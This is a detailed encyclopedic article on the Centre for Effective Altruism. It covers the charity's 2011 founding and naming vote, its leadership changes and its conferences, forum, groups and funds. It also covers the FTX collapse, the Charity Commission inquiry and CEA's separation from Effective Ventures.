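# The Centre for Effective Altruism: history, leadership and role in AI safety

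## How CEA was founded, how it is structured and who has led it

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a nonprofit that started in Oxford in 2011 and supports the effective altruism movement. It runs conferences, an online forum, courses and grant funds, and it backs local and university groups. Effective altruism (EA) is the idea of using evidence and reason to do the most good with one's time and money, and the movement built on that idea. People in the movement try to give equal weight to everyone's interests, however distant the person, and they compare problems before choosing one to work on. Those comparisons have led many of them to a few "cause areas": global poverty and health, the welfare of farmed animals, and threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI. The connection with AI has made the movement better known and brought it enemies. eNCA's *Under fire over AI,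 effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reported the movement's close ties to the companies leading the AI boom, along with accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism.

### Two Oxford projects and a vote

CEA grew out of two smaller ventures. In 2009 Toby Ord, an ethics researcher at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can with his wife Bernadette Young, a physician in training, and fellow philosopher William MacAskill. It started with 23 members, and members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good and is named for the rough number of hours in a working life.

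MacAskill (2014) recalled in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that by about August 2011 the directors of both projects wanted to hire staff. They needed a legal entity to do so and decided on a single charity covering both projects. MacAskill, then managing director of Giving What We Can, pushed for the plan. Michelle Hutchinson and Holly Morgan were the first intended employees, and the charity's working title was High Impact Alliance.

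The group also lacked a word for the kind of person it hoped to attract. Members usually said "super-hardcore do-gooder", a joke that MacAskill had come to see as an obstacle. The directors decided to choose both names by a vote. They sorted suggestions into three lists, for the person (altruist, utilitarian, philanthropist), the adjective (hardcore, rational, effective) and the type of body (alliance, centre, network), and combined them into candidate names. On 5 December 2011, Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin over options such as Rational Altruist Community and Big Visions Network. MacAskill lists 17 voters and thinks the list is complete, but isn't certain. He had favoured "effective altruism" and Hutchinson "rational altruism", but nobody felt strongly about it.

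The name was for a legal entity, and none of them meant the public to see it. MacAskill thought effective altruism was too abstract an idea to catch on. Two colleagues, Mark Lee and Geoff Anders, disagreed, and he later conceded that they were right. 80,000 Hours was using the term on its website by March 2012, and a TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer made it much more widely known in 2013. In *Our history*, CEA takes credit for coming up with the term. It can fairly claim to have named the movement, but others had used the words earlier. Readers of MacAskill's account pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had used "effective altruist" in 2007, and that a wiki had a page called EffectiveAltruism in January 2003.

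CEA dates its founding to 2011, the year of the decision and the vote. The legal paperwork followed in 2012. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) dates the charity's articles to 9 October 2012, and the register data in Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* show that it was registered on 20 November 2012. Giving What We Can (2017) puts the founding in 2012.

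MacAskill and Ord usually get the credit as founders. Ord started the giving pledge, served as president of Giving What We Can and was still on CEA's board in 2021. MacAskill helped to start both Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, argued for creating CEA and for its name, and later ran it. Hutchinson became executive director of Giving What We Can, and Todd led 80,000 Hours and was still doing so in 2021. Seb Farquhar was on the founding team of 80,000 Hours, according to his staff biography, *Seb Farquhar*. He came to CEA to set up the Global Priorities Project, a research and policy team.

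### One name for two organisations

In its early years CEA was the umbrella organisation that the voters had intended. MacAskill (2016), in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, called the arrangement "federal". By the end of 2015 the charity contained Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, the Global Priorities Project, a team called Effective Altruism Outreach and a Central team for shared operations, and all five largely ran themselves. 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, and the founders wanted to keep this idea away from the giving pledge because they worried it would prove controversial. They also expected career advice and donating to appeal to different people. Another reason for keeping the projects separate was that some donors cared about only one of them.

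These reasons weakened as the movement grew. Outsiders had begun to treat the projects as a single organisation called CEA, despite the founders' intentions. Two teams were both trying to build local groups. Decisions that affected everyone went to a committee of project heads, which MacAskill found slow and bureaucratic. In July 2016 he announced that four of the five teams would merge under one management, with himself as chief executive. 80,000 Hours stayed autonomous, with the charity serving only as its fiscal sponsor, lending it legal status. The merger also changed the mission. The old focus had been on donating to relieve global poverty, but MacAskill wanted the new CEA to be neutral between causes and between ways of helping.

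From then on "CEA" meant both the charity and an organisation inside the charity. The trustees' 2021 report uses the name in both senses on consecutive pages, first for the registered charity and then for its project supporting the EA community. That project was one of five, alongside 80,000 Hours, the Forethought Foundation, EA Funds and Giving What We Can.

The inner organisation had shrunk by that time. In 2020 it put Luke Freeman in charge of Giving What We Can and brought in Jonas Vollmer as head of EA Funds, through which donors pool money for grants. By December both projects reported directly to the charity's board instead of CEA's executive director, according to CEA's *Mistakes we've made*. CEA describes this as spinning them off, but both remained part of the charity.

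In September 2022 the charity became the Effective Ventures Foundation, while the organisation inside it kept the name CEA. The charity's operations staff explained in *CEA Ops is now EV Ops* that the board wanted to stop people confusing the two. A sister charity in the United States later took the new name too, and "Effective Ventures" (EV) came to mean the pair. The announcement confused many readers, so Jeff Kaufman (2022) drew diagrams in *CEA Disambiguation* to help them. The distinction still matters when reading the accounts, because the £140.6 million of income that Open Charities shows for the year to June 2022 went to the British umbrella charity and all its projects, not to CEA alone.

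Kaufman's post started an argument about who was responsible for the charity's decisions. He argued that the head of each project had roughly the freedom of a chief executive, so someone who disliked the charity's purchase of Wytham Abbey, a property near Oxford for hosting workshops, should blame the trustees and the people behind the purchase, not CEA's staff. A reader replied that there was only one legal body with one board, so a complaint about CEA was a complaint about the charity. Another worried that five trustees overseeing a dozen autonomous projects could hardly supervise any of them. The critics had the better case on the law, since the projects could not employ anyone and the trustees had the final say over who led them. Kaufman was probably right about daily decisions, but that independence also made thin supervision possible, and CEA had already been through some years of it.

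The umbrella served as a nursery as well. Among the ventures that CEA or its member projects started or helped to start were:

- The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to fight extreme poverty. Giving What We Can incubated it in 2012.
- Animal Charity Evaluators, which began in 2012 as Effective Animal Activism, a division of 80,000 Hours. It merged with another charity, Justice for Animals, in 2013 and took its present name.
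- The Global Priorities Project, set up in 2014 with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wound up in 2016.
- EA Ventures, a 2015 trial at funding experimental projects, which closed within about a year.
- The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research (2018), which supports academic work on how to use scarce resources to improve the world. MacAskill directed it until 2024.

Most of the larger projects have since become independent. Forethought left the British charity in February 2025 and 80,000 Hours left a month later, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025). EA Funds instead rejoined CEA, which has itself separated from Effective Ventures.

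### The succession of leaders

| Leader | Title | In post |
|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | CEO | July 2016 to October 2017 |
| Tara Mac Aulay | CEO | October 2017 to May 2018 |
| Larissa Hesketh-Rowe | CEO | May 2018 to January 2019 |
| Max Dalton | Interim Executive Director, then Executive Director | January 2019 (confirmed October 2019) to February 2023 |
| Ben West | Interim Managing Director | 2023 to February 2024 |
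| Zachary Robinson | CEO | since February 2024 |

CEA says it had five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019 but doesn't list them. Announcements from those years name only four: MacAskill, Mac Aulay, Hesketh-Rowe and Dalton. MacAskill mentioned no predecessor when he took over in July 2016. The fifth may have been whoever headed the umbrella's Central team before the merger, but that is a guess.

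Two of CEA's chief executives were also doing the job before they were formally appointed. In *CEA update October 2017*, MacAskill and Mac Aulay (2017) told supporters that Mac Aulay, until then chief operating officer, had been acting as chief executive for many months while MacAskill represented effective altruism to academics, journalists and wealthy donors. She now took the title, and he became president. Seven months later, CEA gave much the same explanation for the next change in *Larissa Hesketh-Rowe is the new CEO of CEA* (2018). Hesketh-Rowe had been a marketing and communications manager until August 2017, then became head of community and, in February 2018, chief operating officer. She had in practice been running CEA for several months as Mac Aulay cut her hours. Mac Aulay left for a new project that CEA called urgent and highly speculative but declined to name. CEA did not hold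 the kind of in-depth search that it later adopted for either appointment.

Hesketh-Rowe led CEA for about eight months. CEA's *Announcing a change of leadership at CEA* (2019), dated 8 February, reported that she had agreed to step down after talks with the British trustees, the American board and management. It praised her earlier work but gave no reason for her departure. According to *CEA's 2019 Annual Review*, she had left in January, and Dalton, who led the content team, had taken over in the interim.

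CEA says that the turnover kept it in transition and led it to change its mind often about which projects to take on and what role to play in the movement. Its other documents show such changes. MacAskill's 2016 plan included a Special Projects Division for philanthropic advice, policy and research, but in 2017 the division switched to producing content and then merged into the rest of CEA. Mac Aulay reorganised the staff into five teams that autumn, including one for one-to-one work with promising people, and later leaders moved that work into other teams. By the start of 2019 CEA had 20 staff to run ten substantial programmes.

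CEA treats this overload as a separate fault from the turnover, and believes that both contributed to many of its mistakes in those years. It promised local groups an online platform in 2017 and cancelled it in 2018. Staff of its EA Grants programme sometimes promised money verbally without recording the decision, and long waits for payment contributed to financial or career difficulties for some recipients. CEA judges itself fairly harshly in its list of mistakes, but the list mostly leaves out those that affected its staff, who had to work through three changes of leader in about sixteen months.

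CEA also concedes that the board did not always give incoming leaders or leadership handovers enough oversight or guidance, but it does not explain why. The board's make-up may have contributed. MacAskill remained a trustee while he was chief executive, and after he stepped aside he sat on the board that supervised his successors. At the end of 2019 the British trustees were MacAskill, Ord and Claire Zabel, who had joined that year.

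The trustees took more care over the next appointment. According to CEA's *Max Dalton appointed as CEA's Executive Director* (2019), a five-person committee that included MacAskill asked more than 70 people for recommendations and looked closely into about a dozen candidates. After nine months it chose Dalton, who was already in the post. The committee admitted that CEA's work on projects had not consistently met the standard it wanted. Some readers took this to hint at worse problems, so in November the committee softened the text to make clear that it was pleased with the year's progress. A designated trustee would now review the executive director's performance twice a year and meet him regularly.

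Dalton stayed for four years, longer than anyone else so far. He resigned in February 2023, three months after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. He wrote in CEA's *Max Dalton transitioning to an advisory role* (2023) that his mental health had been bad since November, when a job he loved, building a team and a product, turned into dealing with journalists, stakeholders and lawyers at unpredictable hours, and that he was struggling to get out of bed. West ran CEA as interim managing director while Dalton, Zabel and Hutchinson looked for a successor. They received over 400 nominations, spoke to about 60 people and got more than 25 applications, according to the *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO*. During the search they changed the title from executive director back to CEO, because candidates from outside the movement understood it better.

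CEA's *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* (2023) records that both Effective Ventures boards unanimously backed the committee's choice of Robinson. He had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, CEA's largest funder, and then worked at Effective Ventures in the United States. CEA's *Meet the team* still listed him as chief executive in late November 2026. He works under CEA's own three-member board: Jacob Eliosoff, a programmer; Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla, who co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project; and Stien van der Ploeg, who chairs the board and runs Animal Charity Evaluators, which began as a division of 80,000 Hours.

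## What CEA runs: conferences, forum, groups and funds

Most of CEA's programmes aim to find people who might act on effective altruism's ideas, keep them involved, and help them find useful careers or donate more. The programmes differ mainly in how involved their participants already are. A student might start with a website or a university reading group, while someone already working on pandemic preparedness might attend a conference. CEA ended 2025 with 66 core staff, up from 42 a year earlier. It spent $21.8 million on operations in 2025, according to a progress report by chief executive Zachary Robinson and his chief of staff (Zach and Oscar, 2026).

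### Conferences

EA Global, which CEA has run since 2015, is for people who already know the ideas of effective altruism. CEA scheduled three conferences for 2026, in San Francisco, London and New York, and one application covers all three, according to *EA Global 2026*. The organisers turn some applicants away. In *David Solar's Quick takes*, Solar encouraged anyone working on a high-impact problem, or seriously exploring one, to apply, and said the bar is lower than people often assume.

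The conferences include talks and workshops, but attendees spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings, which they arrange through an app. The lead organiser guessed in *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* (2025) that the 1,596 people at that event held more than 10,000 meetings, or about a dozen each. CEA hopes the meetings will lead to jobs, joint projects and good advice. MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group that sent eight people to London in May 2026, listed the World Bank, the research organisation Epoch and Britain's AI safety institute among those it met.

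For years CEA judged its conferences mainly by the number of "connections" they produced, which it calculated by multiplying attendance by the average number of new contacts attendees reported making. By its count, the total since 2018 had passed 155,000 by August 2025. The value of these connections varies widely. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *EAG London 2026*, credits his job at the research group Forethought to a meeting with William MacAskill, whom he had contacted on a whim before the 2025 conference. Another attendee arranged about a dozen meetings at a Utrecht event in 2024 and stayed in touch with no one.

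EA Global drew 2,943 different people in 2025, up 28% from 2,294. CEA credits more email promotion and moving its East Coast event to New York, and says it did not lower the bar for admission. For 2026, the organisers forecast more than 1,000 people in San Francisco, and by early May London had more applications than the year before. In the AFP story that eNCA carried, Robinson said the movement was "on an up right now" and pointed to attendance in New York that October, but the story gives no attendance figure.

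CEA has pushed too hard for attendance before. In 2016 it committed to a large event, sold few tickets and then promoted the conference with fake deadlines and with emails sent in the names of people who had not checked them. CEA's *Mistakes we've made* calls those messages dishonest. The next year CEA made the London conference more selective halfway through admissions, which surprised applicants who remembered the heavy promotion.

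EAGx, a series that local organisers run with CEA's support, suits newcomers better. One team in New York heavily favoured local applicants. Ten EAGx events in 2025, including the first in Nigeria and São Paulo, helped bring attendance to 3,238. CEA also runs smaller EA Summits. It increased their number from three in 2024 to nine in 2025 and has kept adding more. Two calendars on its effective altruism website, *Upcoming conferences* and *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, together list twelve summits between late August and mid-December 2026.

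### The Forum

The EA Forum is a public discussion site that CEA relaunched in 2018. Anyone can post. Users vote posts and comments up or down, and the results help decide what appears on the front page. Votes from users with high scores can count for more. Moderators can warn or ban people who break the rules.

CEA's most disputed decision about the Forum was to move "community" posts, which discuss the movement itself instead of the problems it works on, off the main front-page list and into their own section in 2023. These posts had begun to outpace others in April 2022. CEA lowered their ranking on the front page but didn't check whether that worked, and later judged that it had done too little. After FTX collapsed, arguments about the movement took over much of the site, people came to think of the Forum as "the place for drama", and the number of downvotes doubled.

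CEA reports that downvotes then returned to normal and that most users it spoke to thought the discussion had improved. The drop in downvotes is weak evidence of better discussion, because downvotes would probably fall if fewer people saw contentious posts, even if the arguments were no better. CEA also had a conflict of interest, since criticism of CEA counts as a community post. Still, its users had complained, and anyone who wanted to read the posts still could.

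Use of the Forum fell for two years and then levelled off. In 2025, 11,419 people logged in, about 100 more than in 2024, while CEA more than halved the staff hours it spent on the site. Only 1,798 people read at least 20 posts and also wrote a post or comment. The monthly EA Newsletter had almost 64,000 subscribers at the end of January 2026, but only 14,535 of its readers clicked on a link during 2025.

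### Groups and courses

University groups recruit many of the movement's younger members. A typical group holds introductory events and then runs a "fellowship", a discussion course lasting about eight weeks. CEA trains and mentors the organisers. According to CEA's *Our history*, 208 of them each received eight weeks of mentoring through its accelerator programme in 2022.

By 2025 CEA was running a light support scheme for many groups and a pilot that gave closer support to groups at top universities. Groups in the light scheme produced about 700 fellowship graduates in 2025, up from about 650, and those in the pilot produced 235, up from 113. The pilot groups had only 84 highly engaged members in total, but CEA thinks such groups attract unusually talented people and are more valuable than their size alone would indicate.

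Jessica McCurdy ran the groups team before she took charge of growth across CEA. On leaving, she wrote in *Growing requires growth* (2026) that she had used much of the team's capacity for the growth work and that "the Groups team suffered", though she stands by the decision.

People without a group nearby can take an online course. The courses had 769 graduates in 2025, up from 561, and CEA added a four-day bootcamp for people who want to change careers.

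CEA also pays organisers' salaries at some city and national groups through Community Building Grants. Since 2021 it has limited these grants to selected places and referred everyone else to the EA Infrastructure Fund. EA Netherlands, one of the groups in the programme, runs an introductory course, a co-working space in Amsterdam and an EAGx conference about every 18 months. James Herbert of EA Netherlands has given cost figures that are unusually concrete for a CEA programme. He estimated that each of 87 course completions cost about €149 for teaching and advertising, or €471 including branding and staff time spent on publicity.

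### Community health

CEA made its community health team one of its main projects in 2018. The team takes reports of harassment and other misconduct and advises organisers on whom to keep away from events. It has also helped people in the movement deal with journalists.

The main criticism is that the team isn't independent. The staff who hear complaints work for the organisation that promotes the movement, and they may know the person accused or rely on the same funders. Confidentiality makes this criticism harder to settle, because outsiders can seldom check how the team handled a case. A separate body would remove some of these conflicts of interest, but it might also hear about fewer problems and have less say over who gets into CEA's conferences.

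### EA Funds

CEA launched EA Funds in 2017. Donors who don't want to choose charities themselves can give to it, and managers who know a field pick the grants. Three of its four funds cover animal welfare, global health and development, and the movement's own infrastructure. The fourth, the Long-Term Future Fund, supports work on AI safety, among other things.

The funds ran badly in their first years. Each had a single manager, and Nick Beckstead managed two of them. Some funds paid out less often than donors expected, and the balances on the website were often out of date. In April 2018 CEA promised more information within weeks, but it published none until August, after someone in the movement had raised concerns in a public post. CEA brought in larger teams of managers that October. In 2019 the funds granted $9.8 million.

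EA Funds left CEA's management in 2020 and returned on 1 July 2025. The Animal Welfare Fund, which has a full-time chair, raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The other three funds were in what Zach and Oscar call "maintenance mode" until CEA could hire people to lead them. Loic Watine, previously at the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, became director of EA Funds in January 2026. CEA planned to relaunch the Long-Term Future Fund with a new name and scope.

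### How CEA counts its growth

Until 2025, CEA's teams mostly set their own goals, and some had none. That year, CEA built a shared model that sorts people into six tiers by how deeply they engage with EA. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy et al., 2026) gives results for four of the tiers. CEA set no 2025 targets for the first tier (people who have heard of EA) or the sixth (people who lead within it).

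| Tier | What puts a person in it | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Exploring | For example, viewing three pages of the EA website, clicking a newsletter link or attending a Summit | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| 3. Actively involved | For example, attending an EAGx, finishing a course or using the Forum heavily | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 4. Committing to impact | Attending EA Global, or being highly engaged in a supported group | 3,900 | 4,900 |
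| 5. Actualizing impact | Holding a job that CEA classes as high-impact, after using its programmes in the previous three years | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

CEA aimed for 7.5 to 10% growth in each tier and reported 20 to 25%, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. McCurdy recalls that halfway through the year, nobody was sure CEA would hit the target.

The rise looks real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline suggests. The tiers overlap, because anyone in a higher tier also counts in the ones below, so the 2,000 people added to the third tier include the 1,000 added to the fourth. Most of the people counted in the second tier are website visitors, whose number rose by about 9,000 in a year when CEA redesigned the site. CEA doesn't know who these visitors are and has to guess how many it has already counted elsewhere.

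Some of the percentages for single programmes are also wrong. EAGx attendance rose 13%, from 2,866 to 3,238, but CEA printed 20%. CEA also reported a 233% increase in highly engaged members at pilot universities, when the rise from 36 to 84 is 133%. These errors don't affect the tier totals. A more serious problem, raised by a reader, Vasco Grilo, is that CEA published no tier figures from before 2024, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth merely made up for earlier losses.

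Growth outpaced CEA's spending, at least in the middle tiers. Costs fell by 7% in the third tier and rose by 3% in the fourth. In the second tier they rose by 24%, or by 59% if all marketing and communications are included. Both the growth and cost figures exclude Community Building Grants. CEA's best guess is that including them would have lowered both.

None of these counts shows that CEA did any good. A person can attend three conferences and then take the job she would have taken anyway. The fifth tier comes closest, since it is based on public LinkedIn data about where people work, and most of its growth came from people who had landed new roles. But about 30% came from professionals who already held such jobs and had only just come into contact with CEA. EA Global also selects people who are already working on these problems or seriously considering it, so many of its alumni would probably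 have ended up in such jobs without it. Li and colleagues say they are not claiming that CEA caused the career changes. They also lost access to the data in November 2025 and extrapolated the 20% figure for the full year.

The conferences' effect on donations is a little easier to trace. At EA Global and EAGx events in 2025, 151 people took Giving What We Can's full pledge and 205 took a trial pledge. Giving What We Can estimates that each full pledge leads to $15,000 in effective donations that would not otherwise have happened, and counts a trial pledge as a tenth of that. On that estimate, the pledges are worth about $2.6 million, but CEA has not tried to estimate how much of this is due to the conferences.

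CEA set a lower goal for 2026, 10 to 15% growth in each tier, so that staff could improve the programmes before a bigger push from 2027.

### The 2022 review

CEA has long counted its activities more than it has evaluated them. In 2022 an anonymous reviewer examined its community-building projects one by one for a contest that invited criticism of effective altruism. The reviewer, who worked mostly from public information and concentrated on problems, concluded that CEA had repeatedly taken on more than its staff could do, missed its own deadlines and published few evaluations, so it repeated mistakes in later projects.

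CEA started three grant programmes between 2015 and 2018. The first, EA Ventures, was a trial that gave away very little, and CEA never published a post-mortem although several people asked for one. EA Grants succeeded it in 2017 and Community Building Grants followed in 2018, but both were short of staff. In 2018 and 2019 CEA gave out about $2 million of the roughly $6 million it had intended to grant. It also repeatedly announced dates for new rounds and missed them. This hurt people who never applied, because other donors had reason to think that CEA was already meeting the need.

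CEA admits much of this. It says its promises about EA Grants gave people a mistaken idea of whether the movement needed other sources of funding, and that it never publicly assessed the grants despite promising to several times. It told groups that Community Building Grants would reopen around January 2021, then decided against it but didn't tell them until March. The reviewer found CEA's list of mistakes "worse than nothing" because it left out or played down major failures. That is too harsh, since CEA admits there that Community Building Grants gave out much less than planned. But the entry on EA Grants doesn't mention any shortfall, and CEA last updated the page in January 2024.

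The reviewer also credited the managers who took over in 2019 with hiring more staff who had relevant experience, handing off projects and keeping more of their public commitments, and found that the old problems recurred less often. These managers still preferred to share evaluations with the board and major funders. CEA has defended the lack of detailed public evaluations in earlier years as the right choice for an organisation short of staff. The reviewer's work is a good argument against that view, because it drew on public information and still, according to CEA, revealed problems that CEA's staff didn't know about.

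One of the reviewer's main recommendations was to hire staff whose only job is evaluation. In January 2026, CEA appointed Rory Fenton as director of strategy and made him responsible for building its evaluation function. By then, CEA's public dashboard of programme figures was almost a year out of date. When readers asked about it in February, Li replied that other evaluation and engineering work had taken priority. Fenton told them that measuring CEA's effect on careers and donations was a top priority, but that after a month in the job he was still learning.

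## The collapse of FTX and the rebuilding since

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019. It went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, when it could not return its customers' deposits. A year later, a New York jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy for a scheme that used those deposits to, among other things, prop up his trading firm, Alameda Research. In March 2024, a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

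Before FTX collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known effective altruist in the world. He had once worked at CEA, and two trustees of its parent charity held roles in his philanthropy.

### Bankman-Fried's ties to CEA and its parent

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and made the case to him for earning to give. Bankman-Fried took a job at a Wall Street trading firm and gave away much of his pay. In the autumn of 2017 he left the firm and worked briefly at CEA as director of development while starting Alameda. Mac Aulay, who had just become CEA's chief executive, also co-founded Alameda. She and several colleagues quit Alameda in April 2018 after falling out with Bankman-Fried over how he ran it. CEA announced her departure from CEA the next month.

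Time magazine reported in March 2023 that some early Alameda staff had warned leaders of the movement, including MacAskill, about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. They said that Bankman-Fried lied and resisted basic business controls. None of the early staff told Time that they had expected a fraud on the scale prosecutors alleged. MacAskill declined to answer the magazine's questions while an investigation was under way, and in interviews in April 2024 he said he had known nothing of the fraud. Both accounts can be true, but the complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty were a good reason for caution before anyone tied the movement's name to his.

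By 2022 the ties were much closer. Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation had set up the Future Fund, which gave grants to improve humanity's long-run prospects. Nick Beckstead was the foundation's chief executive and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the fund, and both sat on the board of the British charity that housed CEA. The Charity Commission's report on that charity, *Charity Inquiry* (2024), describes the two roles without naming the men. In March 2022 MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk in text messages that became public through Twitter's lawsuit against Musk.

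The British charity and its American sister charity received about $26.8 million from FTX and its foundation in 2022, most of which went to the American charity. The British charity received roughly £3.3 million, which was small compared with its income at the time, so it could have managed without FTX's money.

### The response

CEA's parent organisation took nearly all the formal actions that followed, because CEA was not a separate legal entity and could not itself settle with a creditor or answer to a regulator. CEA's staff dealt with journalists and with the many arguments on the EA Forum.

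On 10 November 2022 Beckstead, MacAskill and the rest of the Future Fund team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The next day MacAskill wrote on Twitter that he was outraged if Bankman-Fried had deceived customers and misused their money, and that doing so would betray the movement's principles.

The British charity reported the bankruptcy to the Charity Commission on 19 November. On 2 December its trustees said they had excluded fellow trustees with actual or perceived conflicts of interest from all discussions and decisions about FTX. They called these trustees "non-participating". The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December. That month the British charity also stopped being the sole member of the American one, which ended its formal control.

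Neither charity had a chief executive when FTX failed. Early in 2023, *Announcing interim CEOs of EVF* named Howie Lempel, who ran 80,000 Hours, as interim head of the British charity and Zachary Robinson as interim head of the American one. Robinson spent the next year dealing with the consequences of the collapse.

Beckstead and MacAskill both left the British board in 2023. MacAskill had been planning for months to leave, and he left sooner because he was recused from so much of the board's work. A third trustee resigned that February over a safeguarding incident that predated the trustee's appointment. The last two members of the 2022 board, Claire Zabel and Tasha McCauley, left in early 2024. According to Effective Ventures' *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, both had wanted to step down earlier and stayed on to help.

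Effective Ventures (EV) hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known of the criminal fraud. Robinson announced this in December in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. EV did not publish the findings in any detail because, he said, doing so could expose what people had said in confidence and waive EV's legal privilege.

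In the same announcement, EV reported a settlement with the FTX bankruptcy estate. The two charities together paid $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was about $4.2 million, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one. EV said all of the money came either from FTX or from funds whose original donors knew about and supported their use for the settlement.

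The Charity Commission closed its inquiry in May 2024, finding that the trustees had acted quickly and met their legal duties after the collapse. They had ringfenced the FTX money and sought clearance from the National Crime Agency, so that handling it would not expose them to a money-laundering charge. Amy Spiller, the commission's head of investigations, said in a press release that the charity was "on a surer footing for the future" (Charity Commission, 2024).

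The Commission was more critical of the years before the collapse. It was not always clear whether Beckstead and MacAskill were acting for the charity or for FTX's philanthropy. The charity gave trustees and staff no formal training on what counted as a conflict of interest, and until October 2022 it did not require new trustees to disclose conflicts. Staff did not consistently follow the charity's financial policies, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had mishandled a conflict over FTX's grants or acted against the charity's interests.

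The charity's growth helps explain these weaknesses. According to Open Charities, its income rose from £18.7 million to £140.6 million in a single year, while its staff grew from 29 to 49. Robinson has since written that EV and many other organisations in the movement went too far in choosing people for shared values over expertise.

### The argument over accountability

Critics think the movement's leaders faced too few consequences. Mintz's published conclusion covers whether people knew of the crime, but the warnings of 2018 were about character and management. There is still no official public account of which leaders heard those warnings, how they responded, or why they went on to work so closely with Bankman-Fried. The Commission did not provide one, because its job was to decide whether trustees had protected a charity's assets and managed its conflicts of interest. Rebecca Kagan,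 who resigned from the American charity's board in 2023, has said that she left over the leadership's handling of FTX and that serious mistakes went unaddressed.

EV can reply that it returned the money in full, cooperated with the regulator, and tightened its checks on donors and its rules on conflicts of interest. All five British trustees from 2022 have left. In his announcement, Robinson acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern and promised to share other lessons, which he began doing in 2024. EV also had good reason to be careful, since anything it published while the estate could still sue might have cost its projects money.

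EV has a stronger case than its critics on money, but a weaker one on disclosure. Confidentiality was a reason to withhold interviews, but EV could have published a short chronology of who knew what without quoting anyone. The legal risk of doing so also fell once EV had settled with the estate and the regulator had closed its inquiry. The board's turnover is weaker evidence of accountability than it seems, because EV did not present the departures over FTX as penalties for poor judgement.

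### Breaking up Effective Ventures

EV's British trustees decided in November 2023 to turn every project into an independent organisation. Robinson said the events of the previous year had made the disadvantages of centralisation clearer. EV's shared structure had let new projects start without setting up their own charity, but it also exposed them to one another's troubles, because any claim over FTX's grants was a claim on the charity that employed everyone.

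He expected the process to take one to two years. Giving What We Can completed its move on 31 August 2024 and set up its own British and American charities. In the financial year to June 2025, the old British charity transferred nearly £5 million to the new one. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, left in November 2024. 80,000 Hours followed in March 2025, and Non-Trivial, which runs an online fellowship for teenagers, in April. The separation was more legal than social. The new boards 80,000 Hours announced included Anna Weldon, then CEA's chief operating officer and a former member of EV's board.

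Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the British charity, lost money on Wytham Abbey, the workshop venue near Oxford. The charity, rather than CEA, had bought the building in April 2022, and it closed the project in the year to June 2024. It advertised the building at the price it had paid, then cut the price sharply on valuers' advice. The charity reports that it sold the building for £6 million in November 2025, after writing off £8.6 million of its value. By the year to June 2025 the charity's income had fallen to £12.1 million, partly because so many projects had left. It now sells cryptocurrency donations as soon as they arrive. Its trustees plan to wind it down.

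CEA was EV's largest project and the last to leave. In January 2024 it said that leaving would probably take 12 to 24 months, because it had to create legal entities, hire an operations team and transfer visas and intellectual property. Open Philanthropy gave $460,000 towards the cost through the British charity and made a parallel grant through the American one. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) set a target of 1 July 2025 for CEA and EA Funds to leave together. They merged on that date but stayed inside EV, and CEA moved its target for leaving to early or mid 2026.

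One reader asked why CEA should leave EV once it was the only project remaining there. CEA answered that EV's structure required two chief executives, one in each country, while the new structure would need only one.

The spin-out appears to be complete. By late November 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) listed its own three-member board, and one employee's biography described work on the spin-out as a previous job. None of the three board members was on the British charity's board in 2022, although all come from within the movement. The chair, Stien van der Ploeg, also runs Animal Charity Evaluators, and CEA now runs a fund that gives money to animal charities. Such overlaps are common in a small field and are not a sign of wrongdoing, but CEA will need the sort of conflict-of-interest rules that its old parent lacked.

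The break-up also ended an odd arrangement in which Robinson ran both CEA and one of the two charities responsible for it. He became CEA's chief executive in February 2024 but kept his post at EV's American charity. His 2025 staff biography, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Zachary Robinson*, gives both titles. Having one person in both jobs probably made the separation easier to manage, but it left the boards as the main check on him.

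### Budget, staff and "stewardship"

In 2024, CEA cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, and made more than 20 hires. It could do both because staff costs are a fairly small part of its budget, and much of the saving came from cheaper EA Global conferences. In 2025 it spent $21.8 million on operations. Zach and Oscar call that a 7% increase, nearly all of it due to EA Funds and Trajan House, an Oxford office building, both of which CEA took over that summer. Without them, spending was $20.5 million, up 0.4%.

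CEA's figures for 2024 and 2025 don't quite match. A 24% cut worth $5.9 million would put its 2024 spending at a little under $19 million, but a 7% rise to $21.8 million in 2025 would put it at more than $20 million. CEA may have changed what it counts. On either figure, it spent less in 2025 than before the cut.

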